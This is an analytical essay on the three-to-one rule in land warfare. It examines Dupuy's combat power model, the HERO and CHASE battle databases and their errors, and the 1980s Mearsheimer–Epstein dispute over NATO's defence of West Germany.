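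Historians would agree on some of these items more than others. Helmbold and Khan treat strengths and losses as objective, at least in principle. They class posture, terrain and the winner as overall impressions, and call the ratings of leadership and morale "frankly judgmental". Tests of the three-to-one rule therefore depend on an impression of who won, even when the force ratio is accurate.

The collection mostly covers short battles in Europe and North America in the 19th and early 20th centuries, in which the attacking force was between a division and a corps (a group of divisions) in size. It contains no battles from Korea or Vietnam and no sieges of heavily fortified positions, where one would expect the defender's advantage to be largest. After several rounds of correction and the addition of about 59 battles, it became CDB90, the Army's standard database of 660 battles.

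### From weapon scores to combat power

Dupuy's *Quantified Judgment Model* turned such records into a single ratio between the two sides. He developed it in the 1970s and described it in his 1979 book *Numbers, Predictions, and War*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score every type of weapon for lethality, using its rate of fire, range, accuracy, radius of effect and mobility, and reduce the score to allow for how widely troops of the period spread out.
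2. Multiply the scores by the number of weapons on each side, adjust them for terrain, weather and air superiority, and add them up to get the *force strength*, S.
3. Multiply by factors for the circumstances of the battle, such as posture and surprise, which together make up V.
4. Multiply by the *combat effectiveness value*, or CEV, which stands for the quality of one army relative to the other.

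The product is the side's *combat power*, P:

P = S × V × CEV

The model then divides the attacker's combat power by the defender's. A result above 1 favours the attacker.

The second step adds up the weapons' values, but Taylor explains that Dupuy reduced the value of extra anti-tank weapons, air defences and aircraft beyond a certain point. Without this reduction, an army could raise its score by adding anti-tank guns against an enemy who had no tanks, or by replacing all its infantry with aircraft. The allowance for dispersion in the first step does not affect which side has the higher score, because Dupuy used the same value for both sides and it cancels in the ratio.

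Any such scoring system can be criticised as arbitrary. Dupuy devised his own scores because HERO found other organisations' scores too poorly documented to use. According to Taylor, he accepted that his method was arbitrary but thought this mattered less if he applied it in the same way to every battle. This is a fair defence of the model as a whole, since a consistent error in the score for a rifle can cancel between two armies of riflemen, but it is weaker when the armies differ. If the scores overrate artillery, an army that relies on artillery will seem stronger than it was, and its results will look poor for its strength.

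Taylor adds that nobody can safely combine a single curve or factor from the model with other scores, because its values hold only for forces measured in Dupuy's way. He complained that US military simulations had done this with Dupuy's casualty curves.

### How large the defender's advantage comes out

The posture factors are the most direct statement of what Dupuy thought defence was worth. He gave an attacking force 1.0, a hasty defence about 1.3, a prepared defence about 1.5 and a fortified defence about 1.6. The defender's ground has a separate factor, which is roughly 1.05 on flat, bare ground, 1.3 on rolling ground with mixed cover and 1.5 on rugged, wooded ground. If the two armies have the same weapons and equal quality, and nothing else favours either side, the product of the two factors is the force ratio at which their combat power is equal:

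| Defender's posture | Flat, bare ground | Rolling, mixed ground | Rugged, wooded ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (1.3) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Prepared (1.5) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Fortified (1.6) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Most of the values lie between 1.5 and 2, and none reaches 3. A fortified defence is worth only 23% more than a hasty one, while rugged ground adds 43% over flat ground. The table somewhat understates the advantage over an attacker who relies on tanks, artillery and aircraft, because rough terrain and bad weather also reduce the scores of those weapons in the second step.

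These figures are based on equal combat power, which is a test of who should win, so they differ slightly from break-even force ratios, which concern the fraction of its force each side loses. The two measures are close enough to compare. Engel's 2.3 for Iwo Jima is near Dupuy's figure for fortified troops on rugged ground, although the island's defenders were also unusually determined. Fain's results fit less well, since her defenders had the higher kill rate in only one of these three postures, the fortified one.

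Dupuy's factors can be applied to the battle of Champion's Hill. There is no count of guns, so the number of men has to stand in for force strength. Grant had 29,373 men to Pemberton's 20,000, a ratio of 1.47. Pemberton's hasty defence multiplied his strength by 1.3, and his ground multiplied it by another 1.3, for a total of 1.69. The ratio of combat power is then 1.47 ÷ 1.69 = 0.87, slightly in Pemberton's favour. A planner using the three-to-one rule would have wanted 60,000 men for the attack, whereas Dupuy's factors require about 34,000.

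Grant won with fewer men than either figure required, and he lost 8% of his men while Pemberton lost 19%. Something else must have added at least another 15% to his effective strength, since 1.69 ÷ 1.47 is 1.15. HERO's ratings suggest it was leadership. Dupuy's model accounts for this kind of difference with a factor called the combat effectiveness value.

### The three-to-one theory in *Understanding War*

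Dupuy discussed the three-to-one theory at length in *Understanding War* (1987). He accepted the beliefs on which it rests. He agreed with Clausewitz that defence is the stronger form of combat. In passages reprinted in the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities*, he wrote that fortifications have never weakened a defence and that a defender's chances of success rise in direct proportion to the strength of the fortifications. He thought critics had misread the fortified lines that attackers overcame, such as the Israeli Bar Lev Line on the Suez Canal in 1973, because getting through them took a massive and costly effort, and the delay gave the defenders time to mobilise or bring up reserves. He also wrote that, other things being equal, the larger force has always had the advantage.

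Dupuy argued that a ratio of headcounts could not settle whether an attack would succeed. He wrote that "two or three" recent surveys had concluded from the frequent victories of outnumbered attackers that relative strength does not decide battles. He considered such examples meaningless unless the analyst also accounted for surprise, terrain, posture and troop quality. Once these were included, he claimed, the side with greater combat power always wins. He used the same argument in 1989 against the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who was defending the three-to-one rule in a debate over NATO.

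If the three-to-one rule refers to combat power, it sets the ratio far too high. The defender's combat power already includes his advantage, so by Dupuy's reasoning any ratio above 1 should bring victory, and 3 would be overwhelming. The rule makes more sense as a shortcut for a planner who counts only men. Against a prepared defence on rolling ground, 3:1 in men becomes about 1.5:1 in combat power, which leaves a margin for bad luck or better enemy troops. Even against fortifications on rugged ground, the attacker still has 1.25:1 in combat power.

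Dupuy also recorded a companion rule for defenders, and his factors fit it as well. By those factors, a defender with half the attacker's numbers, in a prepared position on rolling ground, has almost exactly the same combat power as the attacker. This explains why soldiers could find both rules useful and still be unsure what would happen between 2:1 and 3:1.

Dupuy held that an attacker willing to accept the losses can always penetrate even the strongest defences. The Dupuy Institute comments that "willing and able" would have been better wording. Dupuy noted that in Virginia in 1864 and 1865 Grant could always achieve temporary superiority where he chose, and although this did not always bring victory, it forced Lee to retreat to a new line. For the same reason, Dupuy insisted that an outnumbered defender still needs reserves. An attacker who strikes in one place can make much of a thin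 line's firepower useless, so a defender who commits every man to the front may have a good force ratio across the theatre and still lose the decisive sector.

### How much the quality of troops explains

The claim that superior combat power always wins has a serious weakness because HERO derived its combat effectiveness values (CEVs) from battle results. Its analysts first calculated each side's combat power without any factor for quality. They then scored the actual result by how far each side accomplished its mission, how much ground it gained or held, and how efficiently it inflicted losses, and converted that score into the ratio of combat power it implied. The CEV was the implied ratio divided by the calculated one, so an army that did as well as one with 20% more combat power had a CEV of 1.2.

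A CEV calculated from a battle's result cannot explain that result. At Champion's Hill, which Grant won, the model without a quality factor slightly favours Pemberton. Calculating a CEV for Grant from the result would make the model match the outcome, even if the terrain factor were wrong or HERO had miscounted Pemberton's men. If the multiplier can be set separately for each battle to fit its result, the model will always rate the winner as the stronger side.

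Dupuy defended his combat effectiveness values by arguing that they were stable. If an army shows about the same advantage in dozens of fights, on different ground and in different postures, an analyst can estimate that advantage from some battles and use it to predict others. His best-known example was the German army. In *A Genius for War* (1977), he wrote that German soldiers had inflicted casualties on British and American troops at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered, whether they were attacking or defending, and whether they won or lost. His model represented this as a German combat effectiveness value of about 1.2 against the Western Allies.

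This finding affects the estimate of the defender's advantage, because the Germans were often defending in the battles from which it came. The Allies would need odds of about 2.3:1 instead of 2:1 against a prepared German defence on rolling ground, and about 2.9:1 against a fortified one on rugged ground. An American officer who fought only Germans in strong positions could reasonably have concluded that the three-to-one rule was correct, even though part of that ratio reflected German skill. If Dupuy overrated German skill, some of the advantage he attributed to it may have come from the position, and his posture factors would be too low.

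John Sloan Brown, a US Army officer and historian of the American 88th Infantry Division, criticized the finding in the journal *Military Affairs* in 1986. He argued that Dupuy's sample was unrepresentative because it matched ordinary American divisions against too many of Germany's best, and that the model's weightings were unsound. Dupuy defended the model and the finding in the same journal later that year, and Brown replied.

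Brown's objection to the sample is strong against claims about whole armies, because comparing selected German armoured and parachute divisions with average American ones measures only those divisions. It matters less for the defender's advantage, provided that the elite units attacked about as often as they defended. Bias in the scores themselves could be a more serious problem. American divisions had a great deal of artillery and air support. If bad weather or shell shortages kept them from using as much of it as the model assumed, their calculated strength would be too high and German soldiers would look better than they were. Consistent results across many battles would not rule out this error, because it would appear in each of them.

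### What the CHASE study found

In August 1984, Robert Helmbold and Aqeel Khan of the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency began coding HERO's tables for computers for the Combat History Analysis Study Effort, or CHASE. Their 1986 progress report covers the first year of work. Their main tests used only each side's initial strength, its losses and the recorded winner, without Dupuy's weapon scores or factors.

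Attackers won 61% of the 601 battles. The share fell from 75% in the 17th century to 52% between 1850 and 1899 and rose to about 66% after 1940, but Helmbold and Khan could not rule out chance as the cause. There was no reliable trend in favour of attack or defence over four centuries of new weapons. The median force ratio was 1.5:1 in the attacker's favour. Attackers were outnumbered in about a third of the battles and had an advantage of more than 3:1 in only about a sixth.

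Having more men helped the attacker only a little. Attackers won 47% of battles at force ratios between one third and two thirds, 58% between two thirds and 1.5, and 74% above 3. Helmbold and Khan concluded that a ratio of 3:1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. When they fitted a curve to the battles outside the 1940s, force ratio predicted the winner only slightly better than giving every attacker the average chance of winning. Their coefficients imply that an attacker had a 58% chance of winning at 1:1 and 65% at 3:1.

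They contrasted this with the view of General William DePuy (no relation to Trevor Dupuy), who had written that in years of wargames at the Army's staff college, defenders started to lose when the attacker's advantage rose above 3:1. An analysis by another Army agency had put the threshold at 2.6:1. Wargames are weak evidence here because their designers decide how much force ratio matters.

Helmbold and Khan then looked for something that did predict victory. Starting from the square law, they derived an index of the defender's advantage. If x is the fraction of the attackers who survive the battle and y the fraction of the defenders, then

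advantage = ½ ln[(1 − x²) ÷ (1 − y²)]

When losses are light, this measure is about half the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's fractional loss to the defender's. It is zero when the two sides lose almost equal fractions, so it can be used to test whether a battle was fought at the break-even force ratio. For Champion's Hill, where 92% of Grant's men and 81% of Pemberton's survived, it is −0.39, well in the attacker's favour.

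Outside the 1940s, this index was closely related to victory. The fitted curve gives an attacker with Grant's figures about an 87% chance of winning. It also correctly predicted the winner in 17 of 18 battles, dating from 280 BC to 1982, that Helmbold and Khan had not used to fit it. The formula omits terrain, weather, morale and surprise, which Helmbold and Khan suggested influence victory through their effect on losses. A commander who sees his force shrinking faster than the enemy's tries to break off the fight.

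This supports the use of the break-even force ratio as a measure of the defender's advantage, since the side that loses the larger fraction usually loses the battle. But the index can't predict a battle's outcome, because it depends on losses that are known only afterward. Defeat may also cause some of the losses, since beaten armies lose men while they retreat. HERO meant to exclude prisoners taken in a pursuit, but Helmbold and Khan acknowledged that some of the recorded losses may have come after one side had broken.

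The report also implies an average break-even ratio of 1:1. The two analysts adopted as their standard Helmbold's earlier finding that, on average, the index was zero at 1:1 and fell by a third of the logarithm of the force ratio. The attacker's fractional loss divided by the defender's is then the force ratio raised to the power −2/3, so both sides lose equal fractions at 1:1. At 3:1 the attacker loses about half the fraction that the defender loses, but 1.4 men for every man the defender loses.

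Taken literally, these figures give the average defender no advantage in losses. This agrees with Fain's fitted line, and the selection effect that Dupuy noticed probably explains it. The difference between this average of 1 and Dupuy's 1.5 to 2 is roughly what one would expect if surprise or better troops typically helped the attacker as much as a prepared position helped the defender, but it doesn't show that his posture factors are right. Helmbold and Khan listed the effect of fortifications on the defender's chances as a question for later work, so their report left the factors untested.

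They tested another assumption common in wargames, that each side fights until it has lost a certain fraction of its men. If each side's limit were independent of the other's, the distributions of losses in victories and defeats would match in a particular way, but they did not. The result fits Fain's conclusion that casualties alone do not determine when a force gives up.

### Errors in the records

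In the 158 battles of the 1940s, the relationship between the index and victory was about a tenth as steep as in the rest. Helmbold and Khan ranked the results, excluding draws, by how unlikely they were under a curve fitted to all the battles. The nine least likely all came from Okinawa in 1945, and five of the next eight came from Italy. They considered whether combat had really changed around 1940 and then changed back before the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, but thought it more plausible that some of the records were wrong.

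While coding the tables, Helmbold and Khan wrote more than 400 reports of gaps, contradictions and unclear entries. HERO had recorded the last phase of Iwo Jima as 32,000 Americans against 2,685 Japanese on a front of 1.8 kilometres, a force ratio of 12:1. Helmbold and Khan doubted that so many men could have fought on so narrow a front. The entry for the Russian Brusilov offensive of 1916 listed the attacker as both stalemated and the winner. Some of the "total engaged" strengths were the numbers at the start of the battle, others were daily averages, and others included everyone who arrived later, but the tables did not show which was which.

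Helmbold (1993), in *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, recounts the attempts to fix this. HERO revised the database in January 1986, marking which kind of strength each entry used and whether the victory was clear-cut, and corrected further errors a year later, but errors remained after both revisions. The Army also hired another company to research 61 of the anomalous battles from scratch, in eight campaigns of the Second World War and the Arab–Israeli wars. Its figures differed substantially from HERO's in virtually every case. Those battles were the most suspicious ones, so the rest of the database is probably better, and the disagreement does not show which figures were right. But Italy and northwest Europe, where Dupuy had measured German superiority, were among the campaigns with unusually many anomalies.

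Even famous battles have no settled numbers. Helmbold compared five databases on Antietam, the battle of September 1862 in which the Union army attacked Lee in Maryland:

| Database | Union strength | Confederate strength | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodart (1908), as revised in 1993 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 1.50 |
| CDB90 | 90,000 | 46,000 | 1.96 |
| Livermore | 75,316 | 51,844 | 1.45 |
| Helmbold's miscellaneous collection | 75,000 | 41,000 | 1.83 |
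| Helmbold's 1961 collection | 70,000 | 39,200 | 1.79 |

The highest ratio is 1.35 times the lowest. Dupuy's factor for a hasty defence is 1.3, so the uncertainty about how many men fought at Antietam is as large as the effect he was trying to measure. Random errors of this size would average out over several hundred battles, but systematic errors would not. For example, consistently counting attackers' reserves but not defenders' would make the defender's advantage look larger than it was.

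## The dispute between Mearsheimer and Epstein over NATO's defence, 1982 to 1989

In the 1980s American scholars argued about whether the three-to-one rule could predict the result of a Soviet invasion of West Germany. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of western Europe, faced the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its eastern European satellites, along West Germany's borders with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, a front soldiers called the Central Region. The Pact had more tanks, guns and divisions. Under the strategy it adopted in 1967, NATO would first fight an invasion with conventional forces and turn to nuclear weapons if those failed. If conventional defence was hopeless, Western leaders might have had only days to choose between losing West Germany and starting a nuclear war.

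The US government tended to be more pessimistic about the balance than academics. James Thomson of RAND called his assessment *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988) and complained that remarks such as "I think the balance is better than other people think" had no analytical content. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and Joshua Epstein, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, both thought that NATO could hold. They disagreed mainly about method, and argued in the journal *International Security*. Charles Kupchan reviewed their work during the dispute, in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989).

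### Mearsheimer's case for NATO

In his 1982 article "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe", Mearsheimer argued that governments start wars when they expect to win fast, and that the prospect of a long war of attrition deters them. NATO therefore didn't have to defeat the Pact, only to make a quick breakthrough look unlikely.

Mearsheimer began with the theatre force ratio. Counting divisions had misled American planners, because until the mid-1960s they treated a Pact division as equal to a NATO one, although the Pact could not afford to equip and man all of its reported 175 divisions. Mearsheimer counted in *armoured division equivalents* (ADEs), which come from a scoring system the US Army devised in 1974. The system rated each weapon against others of its type, weighted the types, and added up the total for each unit. One ADE is roughly the score of an average American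 armoured division.

Mearsheimer put the Pact's advantage below 2:1, provided that NATO mobilised soon after the Pact did. Andrew Hamilton, whose figures Kupchan uses, counted about 81 Pact armoured division equivalents (ADEs) to NATO's 46 after 100 days of mobilisation, a ratio of 1.8:1. After about two weeks, his ratio was less favourable to NATO, at more than 2:1.

An attacker with a theatre ratio of 1.8:1 can still have 3:1 in places. If NATO had spread its 46 ADEs evenly and kept none in reserve, the Pact could have matched them one for one along 62% of the front and had three to one on the other 38%. Mearsheimer had to explain why the Pact could not do this.

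His reason was geography. Hills and forests cover much of the southern half of the border, so a large armoured force could advance there only through a few corridors, near Göttingen, Fulda and Hof. The other main route was the North German Plain. NATO knew these routes and could put troops across them in advance. The width of each route also limited how many brigades could attack at once. Tightly packed units get in one another's way and are easy targets for artillery, so beyond a certain density extra brigades have to wait behind the front.

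In *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen put the theoretical maximum density of forces at one armoured division equivalent (ADE) for every 12.5 kilometres of front. An American armoured division had three brigades, so this is about one brigade every four kilometres. At that density, the Warsaw Pact could have used at most 5.2 ADEs at a time along the 65 kilometres that the British corps defended, however many it had in the rear.

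Mearsheimer assumed that NATO would deploy 30 brigades in the north, with 20 in the line and 10 in reserve. If the Pact had to send in its remaining divisions one after another, NATO would have time to move its reserves to the threatened places. The Pact would then struggle to reach 3:1 where it mattered, or to keep it long enough to break through. Mearsheimer concluded that overrunning NATO quickly would be "a very formidable" task.

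### Whether NATO's brigades would have been there

This argument is weakest in its description of NATO's army. Kenton White compared it with British government records in *Mearsheimer's Folly* (2017). Mearsheimer's diagram of the front showed four British divisions in the line, all equally capable. In the actual plan, two armoured divisions held the line, a third waited to counter-attack, and the fourth, mostly reservists with few anti-tank weapons, guarded the rear about 100 kilometres back.

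The difference is large enough to decide whether the Pact could have reached 3:1. With Posen's maximum of 5.2 attacking ADEs, the local force ratio on the British front depends on how many divisions were forward and how much each was worth:

| British divisions in the line | Each worth 1 ADE | Each worth two thirds of an ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1.3:1 | 2.0:1 |
| Two | 2.6:1 | 3.9:1 |

The counter-attack division would have lowered these ratios once it arrived, so the table describes only the first hours or days of an attack, when a breakthrough would have been most dangerous. Posen's limit is also uncertain. Kupchan points out that nobody had rigorously studied the density at which extra units stop helping, or how that density varied with ground and weather.

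White also disputes Mearsheimer's claim that NATO would notice a Pact mobilisation almost at once and respond without much delay. British intelligence estimated in 1977 that NATO might have one week's firm warning, and possibly only 48 hours. The British chiefs of staff thought in 1978 that calling up reservists would take 15 to 20 days. Shortly before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Western agencies saw no sign of preparations for a large-scale ground intervention.

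Supplies were also a problem. The British chiefs of staff told their government in 1981 that the army in Germany could sustain conventional fighting for no more than four days. Mearsheimer expected NATO to deter a Soviet attack by being able to turn it into a long war of attrition, but an army that ran out of anti-tank missiles in the first week could not do that.

White's evidence weakens the argument as it applies to the British sector, and much of the evidence came from documents that were secret when Mearsheimer wrote. It is less relevant to the American and West German corps, which held much of the rest of the front. It also does not show whether Soviet planners knew how short of ammunition the British were. If they didn't, the shortage would not have made them more willing to attack.

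### Epstein's objections

Epstein criticised the rule that an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to break through. In a 1988 article, "Dynamic Analysis and the Conventional Balance in Europe", he listed nine battles in which, he argued, the attacker had broken through with less. He also cited Dupuy's battle records, in which attackers often won at much lower ratios.

Epstein's broader objection was that a force ratio is static. A *static* model predicts the outcome from the forces at the start, while a *dynamic* one calculates each day's losses and uses the surviving forces to calculate the next day's. A static count cannot show how long a defence will last, how much ground the defender will give up or what aircraft will do, all of which matter when reinforcements are crossing the Atlantic. Of two defences that both face odds of 2:1 on the first day, one might last four days and the other forty.

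When Mearsheimer defended the rule in 1989, Epstein replied in "The 3:1 Rule, the Adaptive Dynamic Model, and the Future of Security Studies". He objected that Mearsheimer had never defined what the rule measured. Mearsheimer had counted forces in armoured division equivalents (ADEs) for Europe, but said that analysts must first adjust the scores when armies differ in skill. He did not explain how to adjust them, as Kupchan confirms. He had also left it unclear which battles counted as breakthrough battles and whether the initial force ratio should include reserves. Without those definitions, a supporter of the rule can reclassify any case that seems to contradict it.

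### The Adaptive Dynamic Model

Epstein had already published an alternative in his 1985 book *The Calculus of Conventional War*. In Lanchester's equations, the two sides shoot at each other until one is gone, and the front never moves. In Epstein's model, the defender can fall back to reduce his losses, and the attacker can press harder or ease off. Each side adapts by comparing its losses with those it is willing to accept.

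McLennan-Smith, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat*, restate the ground part of the model as a daily calculation. It uses these quantities:

- A and D are the numbers of attackers and defenders at the start of the day.
- L_A and L_D are the fractions of their forces that they lose that day.
- T_A and T_D are the highest daily loss rates that each side will accept.
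- R is the *prosecution rate*, the loss rate the attacker is prepared to suffer to keep up his chosen pace.
- W is how far the defender withdraws that day, in kilometres, and W_max is the most he can manage.
- E is the exchange ratio.

Each day has four steps:

1. The attacker's loss rate is L_A = R × (1 − W/W_max). The faster the defender withdraws, the less fighting there is.
2. The defender loses one man for every E attackers lost, so L_D = (L_A × A) ÷ (E × D).
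3. The attacker changes his prosecution rate to R + (T_A − R) × (T_A − L_A) ÷ T_A. If his losses are below what he will accept, he presses harder.
4. If L_D is below T_D, the defender stands still the next day. Otherwise he increases his withdrawal to W + (W_max − W) × (L_D − T_D) ÷ (1 − T_D).

McLennan-Smith and colleagues base their starting values on Epstein's book: 350,000 attackers against 200,000 defenders, a force ratio of 1.75. The attacker accepts losses of up to 30% a day and the defender up to 15%. The attacker starts with a prosecution rate of 15%, the defender can withdraw at most 20 kilometres a day, and the exchange ratio is 1.5.

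On the first day the defender stands still, so the attacker loses 15% of 350,000, or 52,500 men. The defender loses 52,500 ÷ 1.5 = 35,000 men, or 17.5%. This is above his limit, so the next day he falls back by 20 × (0.175 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85, or about 0.6 kilometres. The attacker's losses were half of what he would accept, so he raises his prosecution rate to 22.5%. Repeating the steps gives:

| Day | Attackers | Defenders | Force ratio | Attacker's loss rate | Defender's loss rate | Withdrawal (km) |
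|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 | 15.0% | 17.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 297,500 | 165,000 | 1.80 | 21.8% | 26.3% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 232,500 | 121,700 | 1.91 | 20.7% | 26.3% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 184,500 | 89,700 | 2.06 | 19.2% | 26.3% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 149,100 | 66,100 | 2.26 | 17.5% | 26.3% | 7.3 |

Withdrawing lowers the attacker's loss rate, but the defender's stays at about 26% because the losses fall on fewer and fewer men. If the calculation continues, the defender has fewer than 100 men left after 17 days and the attacker about 50,000. If the defender never withdraws, the attacker destroys his force on the eighth day and again has about 50,000 men left.

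The pace of the fighting does not change the result because the exchange ratio, E, is fixed. At 1.5 attackers lost per defender killed, the attacker always loses 300,000 men to kill 200,000. Although Epstein rejected Lanchester's theory, the ground part of his model therefore predicts the same winner as Lanchester's linear law with the same exchange ratio. The break-even force ratio equals E, which the analyst chooses before the calculation.

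The defence analyst Stephen Biddle pointed out in 1988 that this balance is unstable. In an example Kupchan works through, 1,400 attackers fight 1,000 defenders at an exchange ratio of 1.4, and the force ratio stays at 1.4:1. With 2,800 attackers instead, the force ratio rises from 2.8:1 to about 3.1:1 in two days and keeps rising. If it starts below 1.4:1, it moves steadily in the defender's favour.

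Withdrawal can change who wins once aircraft join the battle. Epstein had separate equations for air power, but a crude calculation shows the effect. Suppose the defender's aircraft destroy the equivalent of 4,000 attackers a day in the example above. If the defender holds his position, the attacker still wins, overrunning him on the ninth day. If he withdraws according to the model, the battle lasts long enough for the aircraft to destroy the attacker's surplus, and the defender wins on the fifteenth day with about 6,000 men left.

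That victory involves losing about 100 kilometres of ground. According to *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, an article in the CIA's online archive, a Soviet advance of 100 kilometres would have put at least 30% of West Germany's population and 25% of its economy under Soviet control. For this reason, NATO's policy was to defend close to the border. A model in which a defender can always trade ground for time suits Iran's deserts and mountains, where Epstein also applied it, better than it suits West Germany.

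The loss rates in the example are also far too high for a whole theatre. Epstein used an acceptable loss rate of 5% in his work on a Soviet invasion of Iran. When he tried 3%, the same side won, but the distance the front moved changed by up to 300 kilometres. Douglas Karo, in an unpublished study that Kupchan cites, reran Epstein's Iranian cases and found that changing force sizes or effectiveness by about 5% could change the winner. Nobody knows the exchange ratio of a future war to within 5%. Yet Epstein used the model to recommend five American divisions and six wings of ground-attack aircraft for the Persian Gulf, instead of the planned maximum of seven divisions and ten wings.

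### Mearsheimer's defence of the rule

In "Assessing the Conventional Balance" (1989), Mearsheimer narrowed the rule to predicting whether an attacker was likely to break through where he made his main effort. It did not predict daily losses or the result of a whole war. The rule also assumed that the two sides' troops had about equal fighting skill, which he thought was true of NATO and the Pact.

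In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) interprets Mearsheimer as meaning that the rule holds approximately for modern mechanised armies if strength is measured with scores such as armoured division equivalents (ADEs), the two sides are equally competent, the defender has prepared positions on good defensive ground, and the attacker attacks head-on. In other situations the defender's advantage is normally smaller. On this interpretation, a successful surprise attack on unprepared troops at 1.5:1 does not contradict the rule.

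Mearsheimer argued that Epstein got some of the numbers wrong for his nine battles and ignored surprise and differences in quality. He recalculated the force ratios with Dupuy's combat power formula, which includes these factors. In his results, the attacker had more than 3:1 in seven of the nine battles and close to 3:1 in the other two.

Kupchan judges that the recalculation shows the nine battles do not clearly refute the rule. But it does not support the rule either. Combat power already includes the defender's advantage, so attackers who had 3:1 on that measure would be expected to break through, as they did. The attacker also won all nine battles. To show that the threshold is 3 and not 1.5, Mearsheimer would have needed a set of attacks at 2:1 in combat power that mostly failed.

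Using the formula also changed the ratio to which the rule applied. Mearsheimer estimated the European balance in ADEs, which take no account of surprise, terrain or the quality of troops. If analysts must make Dupuy's corrections before applying the rule, they must do so for Germany too. A Soviet surprise attack would then have raised the Pact's ratio, perhaps above 3:1 in some sectors. Mearsheimer could reasonably answer that NATO's prepared positions would have lowered it, but ADEs include neither effect.

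Mearsheimer was also sceptical of Dupuy's data, which Epstein had used against him. Kupchan explains that many of the battles in HERO's collection do not test Mearsheimer's version of the rule, because not all of them were attempts at a breakthrough, the defender often had no prepared position, and the force ratios do not reflect the quality of the troops. This is a good reason not to treat the attackers' overall success rate as a refutation. But Mearsheimer then used Dupuy's formula to defend the rule, and Dupuy had based its factors largely on the same kind of battle records.

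Mearsheimer's criticism of Epstein's model was stronger. Like Biddle, he saw that withdrawal cannot change the result of the ground battle when the exchange ratio is fixed. He also doubted the model's assumption that withdrawal reduces the defender's losses. Troops who leave their trenches lose their cover and have to move under fire.

The battle of Jitra in Malaya in December 1941, which both Mearsheimer and Kupchan discuss, shows how badly a withdrawal can go. A Punjabi unit of the 11th Indian Division stopped a Japanese attack at eight in the morning, though it lost some ground. When it began to withdraw at three in the afternoon, the Japanese attacked again almost at once, and by half past four they had routed it. The division had orders to fall back to a town without prepared defences, although a position with strong tank obstacles existed elsewhere.

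Other evidence is more favourable to Epstein. Dupuy found that losses on both sides fall as the front moves faster, because moving troops have less time to use their weapons. Kupchan suggests that the defender's losses may rise when he first leaves his positions and fall once he is clear of the enemy. If so, a short withdrawal under fire is the worst choice, and the defender in the example above makes that choice on the second day, when he falls back 600 metres.

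Epstein partly conceded the point about the exchange ratio. In his 1989 reply he described extending his equations so that the ratio would change with the quality of the defender's position, and he suggested that it might also depend on time and on the force ratio. This would make the model more realistic, but it would also bring back something like the three-to-one rule, because an analyst would have to decide how much a given position helps the defender.

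### Dupuy, Posen and Cohen

Trevor Dupuy replied to Mearsheimer in the summer of 1989 with "Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule". According to *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), he defended his research and identified errors in what Mearsheimer had written about it. That account comes from The Dupuy Institute, his own organisation, so it is not neutral. Because Dupuy believed that the side with more combat power always wins, he disagreed with Mearsheimer about the three-to-one figure and with Epstein about how much could be learned from the starting forces. The journal's editors ended the exchange after his reply.

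Posen was somewhere between the two main opponents. In 1984 he had used a dynamic model devised by the analyst Richard Kugler, and treated the three-to-one rule only as a guide to whether his assumptions were plausible. He claimed less for his model than Epstein did for his. Epstein's model calculates losses and the movement of the front, whereas the user of Posen's sets both, along with the exchange ratio, the build-up of forces and the effect of aircraft, "as he or she sees fit". Posen's model is therefore more a way to work out what someone has to believe for NATO to lose than a prediction.

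Posen also thought the scores gave too much weight to firepower, and he multiplied NATO's by 1.5 to correct this. That correction alone would cut the Pact's theatre advantage in Hamilton's totals from 1.8:1 to 1.2:1. The multiplier is as large as the whole advantage that Dupuy gave to a prepared defence, and it rests on judgement. Anyone who rejected it could reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same count of tanks and guns.

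Eliot Cohen, a specialist in strategy, objected to the whole approach in "Toward Better Net Assessment" (1988). He argued that the optimists, including Mearsheimer and Posen, made assumptions that favoured NATO and paid too little attention to how an alliance of many governments would react to ambiguous warning and how Soviet commanders planned to fight. Mearsheimer and Posen replied in the spring 1989 issue of *International Security*, and Cohen answered them there. Their exchange and the main articles by Mearsheimer and Epstein are on pages 54 to 179 of that issue.

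Cohen's objection matters because a delay in mobilising could have changed the balance by more than any of the disputed formulas. A defender with two thirds of his troops in place faces 1.5 times the force ratio he would face with all of them. White found records that support Cohen on this point. British officials planned for a crisis long enough to allow full mobilisation, while their own intelligence staff warned that there might be only days.

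### What could be settled

Some of the disagreements were about facts that archival research could settle, such as how many men fought in Epstein's nine battles, how many British divisions stood in the line, and how much ammunition they had. White answered the last two questions, and the answers went against Mearsheimer. Whether troops lose more or fewer men when they withdraw is also a factual question, but a proper test would need hourly records of losses, which exist for few battles.

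The dispute over the nine battles was mostly about definitions. Epstein and Mearsheimer could have agreed on every soldier and gun present and still disagreed about whether the attacker had a 3:1 advantage, because one adjusted the numbers for surprise and quality and the other did not. A fair test would have fixed the unit of strength, the area and the meaning of "breakthrough" in advance, then counted failed attacks as well as successful ones. Neither man ran such a test, and HERO's database was not adequate for one, since it lacked ADE scores and did not mark which attacks had aimed at a breakthrough.

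The question that had started the argument could not be tested, because no one had fought a war between two armies with thousands of modern tanks, guided missiles and helicopters on ground like West Germany's. Nobody therefore knew which exchange ratio to use in Epstein's model or which break-even ratio to use in Mearsheimer's. Kupchan thought this uncertainty was too large for any existing model to determine how many divisions NATO required. He believed the government's classified models had the same problem, and cited Davis (1988), *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*.

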